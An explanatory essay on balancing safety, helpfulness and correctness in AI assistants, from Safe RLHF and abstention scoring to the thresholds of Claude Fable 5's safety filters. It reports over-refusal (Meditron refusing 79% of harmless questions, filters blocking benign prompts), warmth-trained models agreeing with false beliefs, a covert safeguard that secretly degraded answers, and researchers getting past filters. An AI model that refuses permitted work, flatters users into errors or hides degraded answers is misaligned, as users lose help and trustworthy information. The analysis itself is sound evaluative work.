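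Dai and colleagues' third round of training used a cost limit of −3, a starting multiplier λ of 1 and an α of 0.04. If the average cost is −1, which is 2 above the limit, ln λ rises by 0.08 and λ rises to about 1.08. If the cost stayed at −1, λ would reach about 1.6 after five updates and 4.0 after ten, because each increase in ln λ is proportional to the current λ.

Among the previous section's three candidates, a weight of 20 on unsafe responses selected A, which broke the 0.10% limit. A multiplier would have had to rise above 60 before B scored higher than A, and few developers would have guessed that figure in advance. This method automates the choice of weight. Developers still make a value judgement when they set the limit, but more people can understand and argue about a limit than a weight.

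The method worked well in its first test. Dai and colleagues started with Alpaca-7B, a small model that gave harmful responses to 53.08% of their evaluation prompts. After three rounds, that fell to 2.45%. Human graders also rated the final model as more helpful, by about 364 points on the Elo scale used in chess. These gains are large, but Alpaca had so much room for improvement that they are weak evidence of how much the method would improve a modern assistant.

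The comparison with fixed weights is more informative. Dai and colleagues tried seven values of the fixed weight ν between 0.01 and 100, with GPT-4 as the judge. Values of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one goal at the expense of the other. Values of 1 and 2 did better, but still fell short of Safe RLHF. This is slightly surprising, because in theory a fixed weight equal to the final value of λ should have the same best solution. A multiplier that changes during training may help the model reach that solution. It's also possible that a fixed weight of 3, which they didn't test, would have done just as well.

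The limit d is in the cost model's own units, so a developer can't copy in a target such as "at most 0.10% unsafe responses" and has to train, measure the unsafe rate and adjust d. The limit also applies to the average cost across responses. If 90 responses have a cost of −5 and ten have a cost of +10, the average is −3.5, which satisfies a limit of −3 even though a tenth of the responses are harmful. Dai and colleagues originally wanted every response to be harmless but settled for the average because reinforcement learning can't easily enforce a condition on every possible response.

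Errors in the cost model matter too. In the third round, it misclassified about one in seven test responses when labelling them safe or unsafe (85.88% accuracy). Training against such a model can reduce harm a lot, but the model can't be used to confirm that the rate of unsafe responses is below one in a thousand.

Later methods address some of these weaknesses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF offers no formal guarantee that the trained model meets its limit, and proposes a version that meets it with a stated probability. That guarantee presumably applies to harm as scored by the cost model, so it would not cover harms the cost model misses. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes another variant that constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average,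 which would help with the ten bad responses above. The paper's own method leaves the trained model unchanged and trades off reward against cost as the model generates text.

### Correctness against answering

An assistant that isn't sure of an answer can guess or admit that it doesn't know. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models guess too much because the usual tests reward it. They propose stating a confidence target, t, in the instructions and scoring answers as follows:

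- a right answer earns 1
- "I don't know" earns 0
- a wrong answer earns −t/(1 − t)

If the model's probability of being right is p, the expected score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero. Multiplying through by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. The model should therefore answer only when its confidence exceeds the target. The table shows the results at 80% confidence.

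| Target t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1.0 | Abstain |

(Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but their formula gives 3.)

The first row is plain accuracy scoring. A wrong answer loses no points, so guessing raises the expected score even when the chance of being right is only 1%. Suppose two models can each reliably answer 70 of 100 questions. One abstains on the other 30, while the other guesses and gets three right. On plain accuracy, the guesser scores 73 and the abstaining model scores 70. With t = 0.75, the guesser's 27 wrong answers lose it 81 points, so it scores −8 while the abstaining model still has 70. With t = 0.9, the guesser scores −170.

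Most tests that developers compete on mark answers as simply right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine worked this way. The tenth gave partial credit, but it could still score "I don't know" below an answer rated fair that contained invented facts. They argue that adding a few tests for hallucination can't fix this while all the main tests still reward guessing. A developer who uses 1-or-0 scores directly as a training reward gives the model the same incentive to guess.

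The developer of a particular assistant can choose the confidence threshold t from the harm that errors cause. If a wrong answer does as much harm as c right answers do good, then t = c/(1 + c). For a child's medicine, the developer might decide that one wrong dose does as much harm as 19 right ones do good, which gives t = 0.95. Kalai and colleagues think this is impractical for a general benchmark, because the harm depends on the question and the user.

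Scoring abstention at zero is also a judgement. If the developer decides that leaving the parent without an answer is as bad as a right answer is good, the scores in the medicine example become 1 for a right answer, −1 for abstaining and −19 for a wrong answer. Answering then has the higher expected score when p − 19(1 − p) > −1, which simplifies to p > 0.90, so the confidence needed to answer falls from 95% to 90%.

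All of this assumes that the model's confidence is accurate. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that models systematically overestimate their chance of being right. If a model is 90% confident but right only 70% of the time, it will answer under a target of 0.75 and lose 0.2 points per question on average. A developer can check for this by comparing error rates at several stated targets, since the share of wrong answers should shrink as the target rises. Better still, training with the penalty rewards the model for correcting its overconfidence, which training on accuracy alone never does.

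### Correctness against being liked

Human preferences can push in the opposite direction. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, people who compare responses often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and reward models learn that preference. A developer who adds a reward for users' approval risks strengthening that preference. OpenAI added such a reward, based on thumbs-up clicks, in a GPT-4o update that it later withdrew.

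*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) tested a related change in isolation. The researchers took 1,617 real conversations containing 3,667 pairs of messages and rewrote the model's replies to be warmer without changing their content. They trained five models on the rewritten replies: Llama-8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o. The test questions covered trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. GPT-4o scored the answers, and the researchers checked its scores against scores given by people.

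The warm models made more mistakes on every kind of question. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.2 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The starting rates were between 4% and 35%. The average increase was 7.43 points, so the range of 10 to 30 points in the paper's abstract can't be typical of plain questions.

The researchers then added personal remarks or false beliefs to the same questions. For example, a user might ask for the capital of France and add that they think it is London. The gap between the warm and original models depended heavily on what the researchers added.

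| What the user adds | Extra errors in the warm models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | About 7 points |
| Admiration or deference towards the assistant | 5.2 points |
| Sadness | 11.9 points |
| A false belief | 11 points |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

A worried parent who guesses the wrong dose is in the bottom row.

Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from Llama-8B on one of them, so the training hadn't simply damaged their general abilities. They refused harmful requests at similar rates. Their answers were shorter, but allowing for length reduced the average effect only to 6.99 points. In the most telling test, the researchers trained two of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. Those models' error rates ranged from 3 points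 above the originals' to 13 points below. Asking for warmth in the system prompt also increased errors, though less consistently than training did.

This is good evidence that training for a warm style can make answers less accurate. It is weaker evidence about approval, because the study measured how warm the text was, not whether users liked it. The study also trained models to imitate examples rather than using reinforcement learning, and it didn't try to train a model to be both warm and accurate. A developer could include examples that kindly correct a mistaken user, but the study doesn't show how much of the accuracy loss that would prevent.

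A developer who tested only general knowledge, mathematics and refusals would have approved most of these models. The developer would have found the problem by adding questions in which the user states a false belief, including some in which the user also says they are upset.

### Safety against helpfulness

Training a model to refuse harmful requests tends to treat the decision as a choice between answering and refusing. This works badly for dual-use questions, where the same information can serve harmless and harmful purposes. Someone who asks which cleaning products produce toxic gas when mixed probably wants to avoid mixing them. A refusal leaves that person at risk, while detailed instructions for producing the gas would help someone with worse intentions.

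OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes training that judges the response instead of the request. The model first learns from examples of reasoning about the safety policy. Reinforcement learning then penalises unsafe responses in proportion to their severity and rewards help, including indirect help such as redirecting the user to something safe. For the cleaning products, a list of combinations to avoid could score nearly full marks for helpfulness with little penalty. Grading by severity also lets training reward small safety improvements, whereas a pass-or-fail score can't distinguish a careless detail from a full set of instructions.

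OpenAI compared GPT-5, which had this training, with o3, an earlier reasoning model trained to refuse. It reports that GPT-5 was safer on dual-use prompts, that its mistakes were less severe, and that it was substantially more helpful. Human and automated graders consistently preferred models with the new training. OpenAI's controlled experiments also favoured safe completions, and they are better evidence for the method because GPT-5 and o3 differ in many other ways.

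*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* deals with models that reason before answering but decide to refuse almost at once, so their reasoning has no effect. Kim and Kumar trained a small model, SEAR-1.5B, with different rewards for different parts of the same response. On harmful prompts, they rewarded the reasoning for exploring harmful interpretations, up to a cap, and the final answer for being safe. On harmless prompts, they rewarded the response for being helpful. The idea is that a model can better recognise a harmless request after thinking through what a harmful reading would involve.

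When Kim and Kumar rewarded each whole response with the sum of its reasoning and answer scores, the reasoning became far more harmful than necessary, even on harmless prompts, and helpfulness fell. The sum didn't separate the points earned by the reasoning from those earned by the answer. Applying each reward only to its own part of the response solved the problem.

Safety was the share of attacks that the model resisted, using two automated methods for getting around refusals. Compliance was the share of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts that it didn't refuse. SEAR's combined score was 0.930, against 0.892 for a model trained only to give safe final answers on harmful prompts and 0.910 for one trained on the summed reward. The comparison is fair because all three started from the same model and had the same training data. SEAR also beat TARS-7B, a model more than four times its size,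 which scored 0.909.

The combined score is the quadratic mean of safety and compliance, which is the square root of the average of their squares. This average is lenient because a very high score on one measure raises it more than a low score on the other lowers it. A model that resisted every attack and refused every harmless request would score 0.71. Developers who copy the method should also consider who can see the reasoning, because that reasoning is deliberately harmful.

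Nghiem, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Safety and Helpfulness in Healthcare AI Assistants through Iterative Preference Alignment*, studied the trade-off in medical assistants. In each cycle, a model answered thousands of medical prompts at four levels of harmfulness, and a judge model marked each response as accepting, cautious or refusing. The researchers then trained the model on those marks with two methods that learn directly from labelled responses without a separate reward model, and kept the better result. They picked it with this score:

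0.6 × safety score + 0.4 × (1 − wrong refusal rate)

The safety score gives credit for suitable caution on harmful prompts and for direct answers to harmless ones. The wrong refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts that the model refused or answered cautiously.

After one cycle in which the models judged themselves, the safety score rose from 0.62 to 0.67 for Llama-3B, from 0.63 to 0.71 for Llama-8B and from 0.56 to 0.60 for Mistral-7B. Mistral-7B also wrongly refused or hedged on more harmless medical questions, up from 17% to 23%. Meditron-8B, a model with extra medical training, had the biggest gain in safety score, from 0.57 to 0.81, which is the source of the paper's headline figure of 42%. But its wrong refusals rose from 17% to 79%, which would make it of little use as an assistant.

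On these figures, Meditron's score on the measure the researchers used to choose between models would have fallen from about 0.67 to 0.57. It would have risen only if the weight on safety were above about 0.72. Nghiem and colleagues say that developers should set this weight to reflect their risk tolerance rather than treat it as a fixed constant. They suggest that an assistant for triage, where wrong refusals frustrate patients, needs a different weight from one that supports doctors' decisions.

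The choice of judge also changed the balance between safety and wrong refusals, even with the same weight. Meditron and Mistral made fewer wrong refusals but had lower safety scores when trained with marks from an ordinary copy of Llama-3B than with marks from a copy trained to imitate GPT-4o-mini. Meditron's own judgements also understated how often it was refusing, so a developer who relied on them would have noticed the problem late.

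### Moving the frontier and moving along it

These results do not prove that every gain in safety reduces helpfulness, or that good training removes the conflict. A new model moves the frontier if it improves one goal without making another worse and no setting of the old method could have matched it. Otherwise, it may just be a different compromise.

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) is a useful test because it applies three training methods to the same three models. The first, supervised fine-tuning, trains a model to imitate good responses. The second adds written reasoning about why a request is safe or harmful. The third, preference training with an algorithm called ORPO, shows the model a better and a worse response to each prompt. The table gives the share of harmful prompts from the WildJailbreak test set that got past the model's defences, and then the share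 of harmless prompts that the model refused.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.5% / 6.0% | 59.1% / 0.4% | 51.2% / 17.2% |
| Imitation | 47.8% / 59.6% | 44.2% / 36.0% | 35.3% / 62.4% |
| Imitation with reasoning | 45.3% / 42.8% | 38.6% / 0.8% | 36.6% / 24.0% |
| Preference | 21.8% / 34.4% | 3.4% / 31.6% | 18.8% / 32.0% |

For Gemma, adding reasoning to the training examples improved both measures over plain imitation. Compared with the untrained model, it cut successful attacks by about 20 points and barely changed over-refusal, which is about as close as any of these studies comes to improving safety without a trade-off. On StrongREJECT, another set of harmful prompts, attacks succeeded 7.9% of the time instead of 72.1%.

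For Gemma, moving from reasoning to preference training cut successful attacks by another 35 points but raised over-refusal by about 31. The trade-off was milder for Qwen, where successful attacks fell by 18 points and over-refusal rose by 8. For Llama, preference training beat both forms of imitation on both measures, so a developer would have no reason to choose either form of imitation based on these figures.

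The methods weren't compared on identical training data, because the preference method needed paired responses. Nguyen and colleagues also counted refusals by looking for set phrases, which would miss an answer that buries its help in warnings. Still, the counting method alone is unlikely to explain differences of 30 points. Plaut's downward line, on which safer models were less helpful, came from a single training method. In Nguyen and colleagues' results, changing the method changed the compromise but only sometimes improved it.

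By this standard, the evidence for Safe RLHF is fairly strong, because Dai and colleagues compared it with seven fixed weights rather than one. SEAR's comparison is well matched, but a combined score can't establish on its own that both goals improved. OpenAI reports gains on both goals for safe completions, though it trained the models and ran the tests itself. Meditron's 42% gain in safety came mostly from giving up performance on the other goal, which is a bad trade for most purposes. The warmth study shows why measuring two goals may not be enough, since the damage there was to a third.

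Some of the conflict will remain however good the training is, because the assistant lacks information. Suppose 1,000 people send the same message and ten of them intend harm. If nothing else distinguishes them, the assistant has to treat them all alike, so refusing the ten means refusing the other 990. A partial answer can reduce the harm while keeping most of the help, so safe completions can work better than a choice between answering and refusing. Asking what the information is for may help too, though people can lie. Missing information also limits correctness. A model that doesn't know the dose can't give a reliable answer, and changing t only changes whether it guesses. Teaching it the dose, or giving it a reference to consult, can improve both correctness and helpfulness.

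The same training can also affect similar-looking models differently. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, made two versions of a small model that differed only in the last text they were trained on before learning to act as assistants. For one version this was ordinary web pages, and for the other it was discussions of harmful requests and how to handle them. After identical instruction training, the two were closely matched on refusals and general ability. Both then received the same preference training, which wasn't specifically about safety. Refusals of harmful requests fell by 32.2 points in the version trained on web pages and by 24.0 points in the other.

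That difference shrank to almost nothing when the final training text was a tiny fraction of all the text used to train the model, so it may not matter much for the largest assistants. But both versions lost refusals, and the same could happen whenever a developer adds a round of training to make an assistant more pleasant or useful. A weight or limit that worked for the last model may not suit the next one, and a safety result from before the final round of training doesn't show how safe the finished model is.

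## Choosing how readily a safety filter blocks

Training never removes every harmful response, so developers often add a safety filter. The filter scores how likely each request or response is to be harmful and blocks any that score above a chosen cut-off, called the operating point. Developers can move the cut-off without retraining the model. Lowering it reduces misses (harmful content that gets through) but increases false blocks (acceptable content that the filter stops).

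### Weighing a false block against a miss

Suppose a request has a probability p of being harmful, a false block costs F and a miss costs M. Blocking the request has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, because it does damage only if the request was harmless. Letting it through has an expected cost of p × M. Blocking is therefore better when p × M > (1 − p) × F, which simplifies to:

p > F/(F + M)

If a miss is 999 times as bad as a false block, the filter should block any request whose probability of being harmful is above 1/(1 + 999), or 0.1%. It should therefore block a request that is 99.8% likely to be harmless, because the remaining 0.2% is above that threshold. The sender will probably find this unreasonable, but it's the right decision if the 999-to-1 ratio is right.

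F depends on what happens after the block. A refusal leaves the user without an answer, whereas a fallback has a less capable model answer the request. If the fallback reduces F from 1 to 0.2, the threshold drops to 0.2/(0.2 + 999), or about 0.02%, so a developer with a good fallback should block more readily.

A fallback to a weaker model plausibly loses a fifth as much helpfulness as a refusal. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself on a test called Agents' Last Exam. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that its filters diverted to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. If the two groups of tasks were equally hard, a fallback lowered the pass rate by 5.2 points, a little under a quarter of the 22.8 points a refusal would have lost. They probably weren't equally hard, so this is only a rough guide.

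Fallback also changes M, because the weaker model may still give a malicious user some help. M should include only the extra harm the stronger model would have enabled. If the weaker model would enable 40% of the harm, M falls from 999 to about 599 and the threshold rises from 0.02% to 0.03%. The ideal fallback model handles ordinary work well but is poor at the dangerous task.

### Rare harm and many false blocks

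The hypothetical assistant from earlier sections handles 10 million conversations a day. Suppose each contains one request, and 1,000 of those requests are harmful and fall in a guarded domain such as biological weapons. Suppose also that a filter blocks 95% of the harmful requests and 0.5% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000 | 9,999,000 |
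| Blocked | 950 | About 50,000 |
| Let through | 50 | About 9,949,000 |

The filter blocks about 53 harmless requests for every harmful one, so a blocked request has only a 1.9% chance of being harmful. This is due to the base-rate effect. Harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by 9,999 to one, so even a tiny error rate on harmless requests produces most of the blocks.

The filter can still be worth running. With M at 999F, the losses from its false blocks and from its 50 misses are each about 50,000F a day. Without the filter, the losses from the 1,000 harmful requests would be 999,000F a day.

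The filter's false blocks also count towards the assistant's other targets. Candidate B, which the developer chose earlier, had an over-refusal rate of 0.9% against a limit of 1%. If the filter refuses outright, and its false blocks fall on requests the model would have answered, the total rises to about 1.4% and B no longer qualifies. Fallback would bring B back under the limit, because a weaker answer isn't a refusal, but 50,000 people a day would still get worse answers. A developer who uses fallback should set a separate target for how often it happens.

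The next table shows how quickly false blocks grow as the cut-off moves. It assumes that the scores of harmful and harmless requests follow two bell curves of equal width, spaced to give the 95% and 0.5% above. Real scores won't be this tidy, but the pattern is typical.

| Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked per day | Extra false blocks for each extra harmful request caught |
|---|---|---|
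| 80% | 3,600 | – |
| 90% | 16,500 | 130 |
| 95% | 50,000 | 670 |
| 99% | 291,000 | 6,000 |
| 99.9% | 1,290,000 | 111,000 |

If a miss is 999 times as bad as a false block, the developer should lower the cut-off until catching one more harmful request would mean 999 more false blocks. On these curves, that happens when the filter catches about 94% of harmful requests and blocks about 40,000 harmless ones. If a fallback cuts F, the harm done by each false block, to a fifth, the filter should catch about 97% and divert about 115,000 harmless requests, nearly three times as many.

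The average of 53 false blocks per harmful request is a poor guide to this decision because it includes the easy cases that any sensible cut-off would catch. The developer needs to know how many more false blocks lowering the cut-off one more step would cause for each additional harmful request caught.

### Where the cost rule fails

The rule works only if the scores are true probabilities, and raw filter scores rarely are. Developers usually train filters on data with a far higher share of harmful examples than live traffic. If half the training examples were harmful, a score of 90% means odds of 9 to 1 that a request in that data is harmful. In the traffic above, the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 9,999, or a probability of about 0.09%, which is just below the 0.1% threshold. A developer who applied the 0.1% threshold directly to raw scores would block a very large number of harmless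 requests.

Checking that requests have a 0.1% chance of being harmful takes a lot of labelling, because graders should expect to find only about ten harmful ones among 10,000 such requests.

The rule also requires F and M to be measured on the same scale. A weaker answer about a homework problem is a nuisance, while help with a biological weapon could contribute to thousands of deaths, and nobody has a reliable way to weigh one against the other. As M becomes very large, F/(F + M) approaches zero and the rule in effect blocks the whole domain. The formula gives very different filters depending on whether M is a thousand or a million times F, and a developer may not know which ratio is right.

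M can also change while the model stays the same. Anthropic has drafted a scale for how serious it is when someone gets past a filter, and one of its criteria is how much the person gains beyond existing tools. One example is a model that helps someone find Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw. That help would have been serious in December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw, but it scores zero today because every scanner detects it.

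Attackers also choose how their requests look, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) warns that sophisticated actors disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research. A filter could therefore be perfectly calibrated across all traffic and still give low scores to the requests that matter most. The filter's mistakes also aren't independent. Someone who gets one harmful request through can probably get similar ones through, so a 5% miss rate doesn't mean a three-step plan has only a one in 8,000 chance of succeeding.

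### Calibrating the threshold to a miss rate

A developer who can't put a number on M can choose a maximum miss rate instead, much as Safe RLHF replaced a weight on harm with a limit. The developer then uses labelled examples kept out of the filter's training to set the cut-off.

A developer who has 199 harmful requests and wants to miss at most 5% of new ones can sort the 199 scores and set the cut-off at the tenth lowest, so that the filter blocks that score and everything above it. If a new harmful request comes from the same population, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 200 gaps below, between or above the existing scores. Ten of those gaps are below the cut-off, so the chance of a miss is 10/200, or 5%. This reasoning doesn't require the scores to be calibrated or to follow a bell curve, and it is the basis of conformal risk control, a family of statistical methods that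 choose a threshold to keep an expected error rate below a limit.

The guarantee holds on average over the samples the developer might have drawn, so a developer who happened to draw 199 unusually obvious examples would set the cut-off too high. A stronger guarantee needs more data. If the cut-off is the lowest score among n harmful examples, the chance that the true miss rate exceeds 0.1% is 0.999ⁿ. Getting that chance below 5% takes 2,995 harmful requests of the kind the filter is meant to stop. Few developers will have that many realistic requests about biological weapons.

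This method doesn't guarantee a limit on false blocks, so the developer has to measure them separately and may find that no threshold meets both limits. A single threshold for several kinds of harm can also keep the overall miss rate at 5% while missing none of one kind and a fifth of another. The bigger weakness is that the guarantee on missed harm assumes new requests resemble the developer's sample. Attackers change their requests once they learn what the filter blocks, and the guarantee then no longer holds.

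### Claude Fable 5 and its safety margin

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and its announcements describe in unusual detail how the company chose an operating point. Fable uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered with some safeguards removed, but only to a small group of trusted partners. Anthropic considered the model's cybersecurity and biology skills too dangerous to offer to everyone without strong filters.

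In its launch post, Anthropic said requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (using one model's output to train a competing one) would go to Opus 4.8, and users would see a notice each time. It argued that an answer from Opus was far better than a refusal. It said it had tuned the filters conservatively and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests.

In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic explains that it sets its filters to block some requests it knows are probably benign, a band it calls the safety margin. It made this margin much larger for Fable than for any earlier launch. The table shows how Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests.

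| Category | Examples | What Fable's filter does |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Blocks |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a client's defences by attacking them | Blocks |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allows many requests, but blocks a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, security training | Aims to allow, with some false blocks |

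Most requests in the margin are low-risk. The margin gives the filter room for error and limits what people gain by getting past it, because someone who gets slightly further than the filter should allow will usually reach only requests in the margin, which are very unlikely to be harmful. The cost rule does not account for this. If attackers can make a request look somewhat safer than it is, the developer needs a lower cut-off than the rule gives.

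Anthropic launched Fable with a margin that blocked almost all biology queries, because dangerous and beneficial work can look alike. To make a live vaccine, for example, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic said the alternative was to delay the launch by weeks or months while it built a more precise filter.

That is a fair defence of a short delay for biologists, since they could still use Opus 4.8 and everyone else got a better model sooner. The defence weakens over time, because Anthropic could have finished a better filter by then.

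Anthropic also reduced the cost of each false block. According to *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), customers paid no Fable charge for the text they had sent if the filter blocked it before Fable began to answer. When Opus took over, they paid 10% of Opus's usual price for that text, instead of the 125% or 200% that switching models would normally cost.

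The reduction in F was uneven, though. Businesses using Fable's API had to request fallback on every call, or a blocked call ended in a refusal. After one block, later turns in the same conversation could also go straight to Opus, so a false block early in a long session might deprive the user of many good answers.

### The safeguard that users couldn't see

At launch, Fable had another safeguard, aimed at people building leading AI models. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original passage from the system card, the safety document that accompanies a model. Fable would still answer requests for help with this work, but Anthropic would make the answers less effective without telling the user. Anthropic's methods included changing the prompt and adjusting the model's internal activity.

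The covert restriction drew angry criticism. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Nathan Lambert, who researches openly available models, called the restriction "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said it strengthened the argument that AI safety was a pretext for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of Fast AI objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while undermining anyone else who tried, which would increase the imbalance of power.

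The next day, Anthropic replaced the hidden safeguard with a visible fallback like the others. The changelog in its *System Card* (2026) dates the change to 11 June. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement explaining the original decision. According to the statement, a visible safeguard takes time to build because people can probe it, so it has to be robust, while an invisible one can be narrower and wrongly block fewer requests. Anthropic called its original decision "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

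Anthropic's reasoning about the number of false blocks may well have been right, but it was wrong to treat a hidden false block as no more harmful than a visible one. A user who sees a notice can rephrase the request, switch models or complain. A user who unknowingly receives a worse answer may build on it, and the developer never hears about the mistake. Hidden degradation also sacrifices correctness, while fallback at least gives the user another model's undegraded answer. Anthropic made the better choice when it accepted more false blocks in return for visibility. Its spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more of them while it refined the filters.

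### How often Fable's filters blocked

Press reports have given very different figures for how often these safeguards acted, partly because the figures describe different things.

| Figure | Where it comes from | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 5% of sessions | Anthropic's launch post | Visible fallbacks for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation |
| About 0.03% of traffic, in fewer than 0.1% of organisations | The original system card | The hidden safeguard on developing AI models |

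Some reports also gave a figure of 0.05% of queries. Neither the launch post nor the system card passage that Willison quotes includes it, so it isn't a reliable figure for either safeguard.

The share of sessions with a block also differs from the share of requests blocked. If every session had 20 requests and the filter blocked one request in 5% of sessions, it would block 0.25% of all requests. All of these figures include justified blocks, so none of them is a false-block rate.

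Averages also hide how unevenly a safeguard affects users. If all of that 0.03% of traffic came from 0.1% of organisations, and those organisations sent an average amount, the safeguard would have affected about 30% of their requests. Similarly, a biologist might see fallbacks on nearly every request, while someone who never asks about biology might see none.

The complaints fit that pattern. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* describes bug reports of benign messages being blocked, including a refusal to help edit a software security specialist's CV. Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist, complained that the filter flagged the word "cancer". Osmani, a software developer, lost Fable's help with a statistics calculator for clinical trials. He thought the filters had a reasonable aim but blocked too much beyond it. Understanding AI published an article titled *Anthropic’s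 Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Goldman reports that even Andrej Karpathy, who had just joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy".

Complaints can't show how often the filter blocks requests, because people who never trigger it have nothing to report. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on LessWrong, describes hardly ever triggering it. But tests support the complaints about science. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. The lower score is the relevant one for a scientist whose software has no fallback when Fable refuses.

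Outsiders can measure false blocks. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* put harmless academic questions to Fable and counted how many its filter blocked, with Opus 4.8 as a comparison. According to the paper, the results describe the filter only at the time of testing, because Anthropic can change the filter without changing the model. A developer therefore needs to record both the filter version and the model version, or it will soon be unable to interpret its own measurements.

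### A stricter filter in July, a narrower one in August

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on both models. It had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got past Fable's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic couldn't verify users' nationalities in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Fable returned on 1 July with a new filter that, according to Anthropic, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In exchange, it flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic didn't publish the size of that increase.

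The cost rule gives little support for this change. Anthropic found in tests that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the one demonstration of an attack. M was therefore small for these requests, while the false blocks affected some of the most common uses of the assistant. The filter is easier to justify as part of restoring access, because suspending the model in effect blocks every request, and some extra friction in debugging is clearly preferable to that.

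In August, Anthropic changed its biology filter to block less readily. It rewrote the rules for what the filter should block, consulted experts inside and outside the company, produced new training data and retrained the filter. Anthropic says this cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its own testing. Users should notice the difference most on everyday health questions, such as what a symptom or lab result means or a parent's question about paracetamol, which Fable itself is now more likely to answer.

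Professional biologists gained much less. Fable still sends requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, now Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledges that Fable isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

Raising the cut-off alone would also have reduced fallbacks, but the filter would have missed more harmful requests. Anthropic says the new filter is better at telling benign requests from dual-use ones, and that it checked the filter still generally triggers on harmful requests. If so, retraining improved the trade-off between fallbacks and misses, rather than only reducing one by increasing the other. But Anthropic gave no miss rate before or after the change, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the 85% came from a better filter and how much from a more permissive one.

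Anthropic has since varied its approach by model and subject. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* says that biology questions can trigger a switch to another model from Opus 5.5 but not from the less capable Opus 5, which is weaker than Fable at the research that worries the company most. Both Opus models refuse attempts to extract their internal reasoning, without switching to another model.

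Anthropic now charges for some requests that its biology, distillation and AI-development filters block before any answer appears, to deter coordinated attacks on the filters. It doesn't charge for these early blocks in other categories. It says the categories it charges for had the lowest false-block rates as of September 2026, so fewer innocent users should be charged for requests blocked by mistake.

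### GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI made a similar choice a month after Fable's launch. It reports that the cybersecurity safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models. OpenAI accepts that this inconveniences harmless users and lets them retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. In ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, the user chooses to retry, whereas Anthropic's apps switch models automatically by default.

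A filter that blocks ten times as many requests may not stop ten times as much harm. In the invented example, lowering the cut-off to catch 95% of harmful requests instead of 80% raises total blocks more than elevenfold, from about 4,400 to 51,000 a day, but raises harmful requests caught only from 800 to 950. OpenAI may have done much better than that, but the tenfold figure doesn't show whether it did, because "potentially harmful" covers a lot of legitimate security work.

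OpenAI's filter works in stages, which helps with the base-rate effect. A fast classifier first picks out conversations about biology or cybersecurity. A slower reasoning model then checks whether the content breaks the policy and blocks it if so. Suppose the classifier sends the slower model 99% of the 1,000 harmful requests in the example and 1% of the harmless ones. The slower model then examines 990 harmful requests and about 100,000 harmless ones. If it blocks 96% of the harmful requests and 5% of the harmless ones, the filter still stops 950 harmful requests, but with about 5,000 false blocks instead of 50,000. The slow check is practical because so few requests reach it.

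On deliberately difficult test cases, OpenAI's system caught 94.8% of high-risk biology content and 80.6% of high-risk cybersecurity content. Judging the filter's setting also requires the rate at which it blocks harmless content, which OpenAI doesn't list beside these figures.

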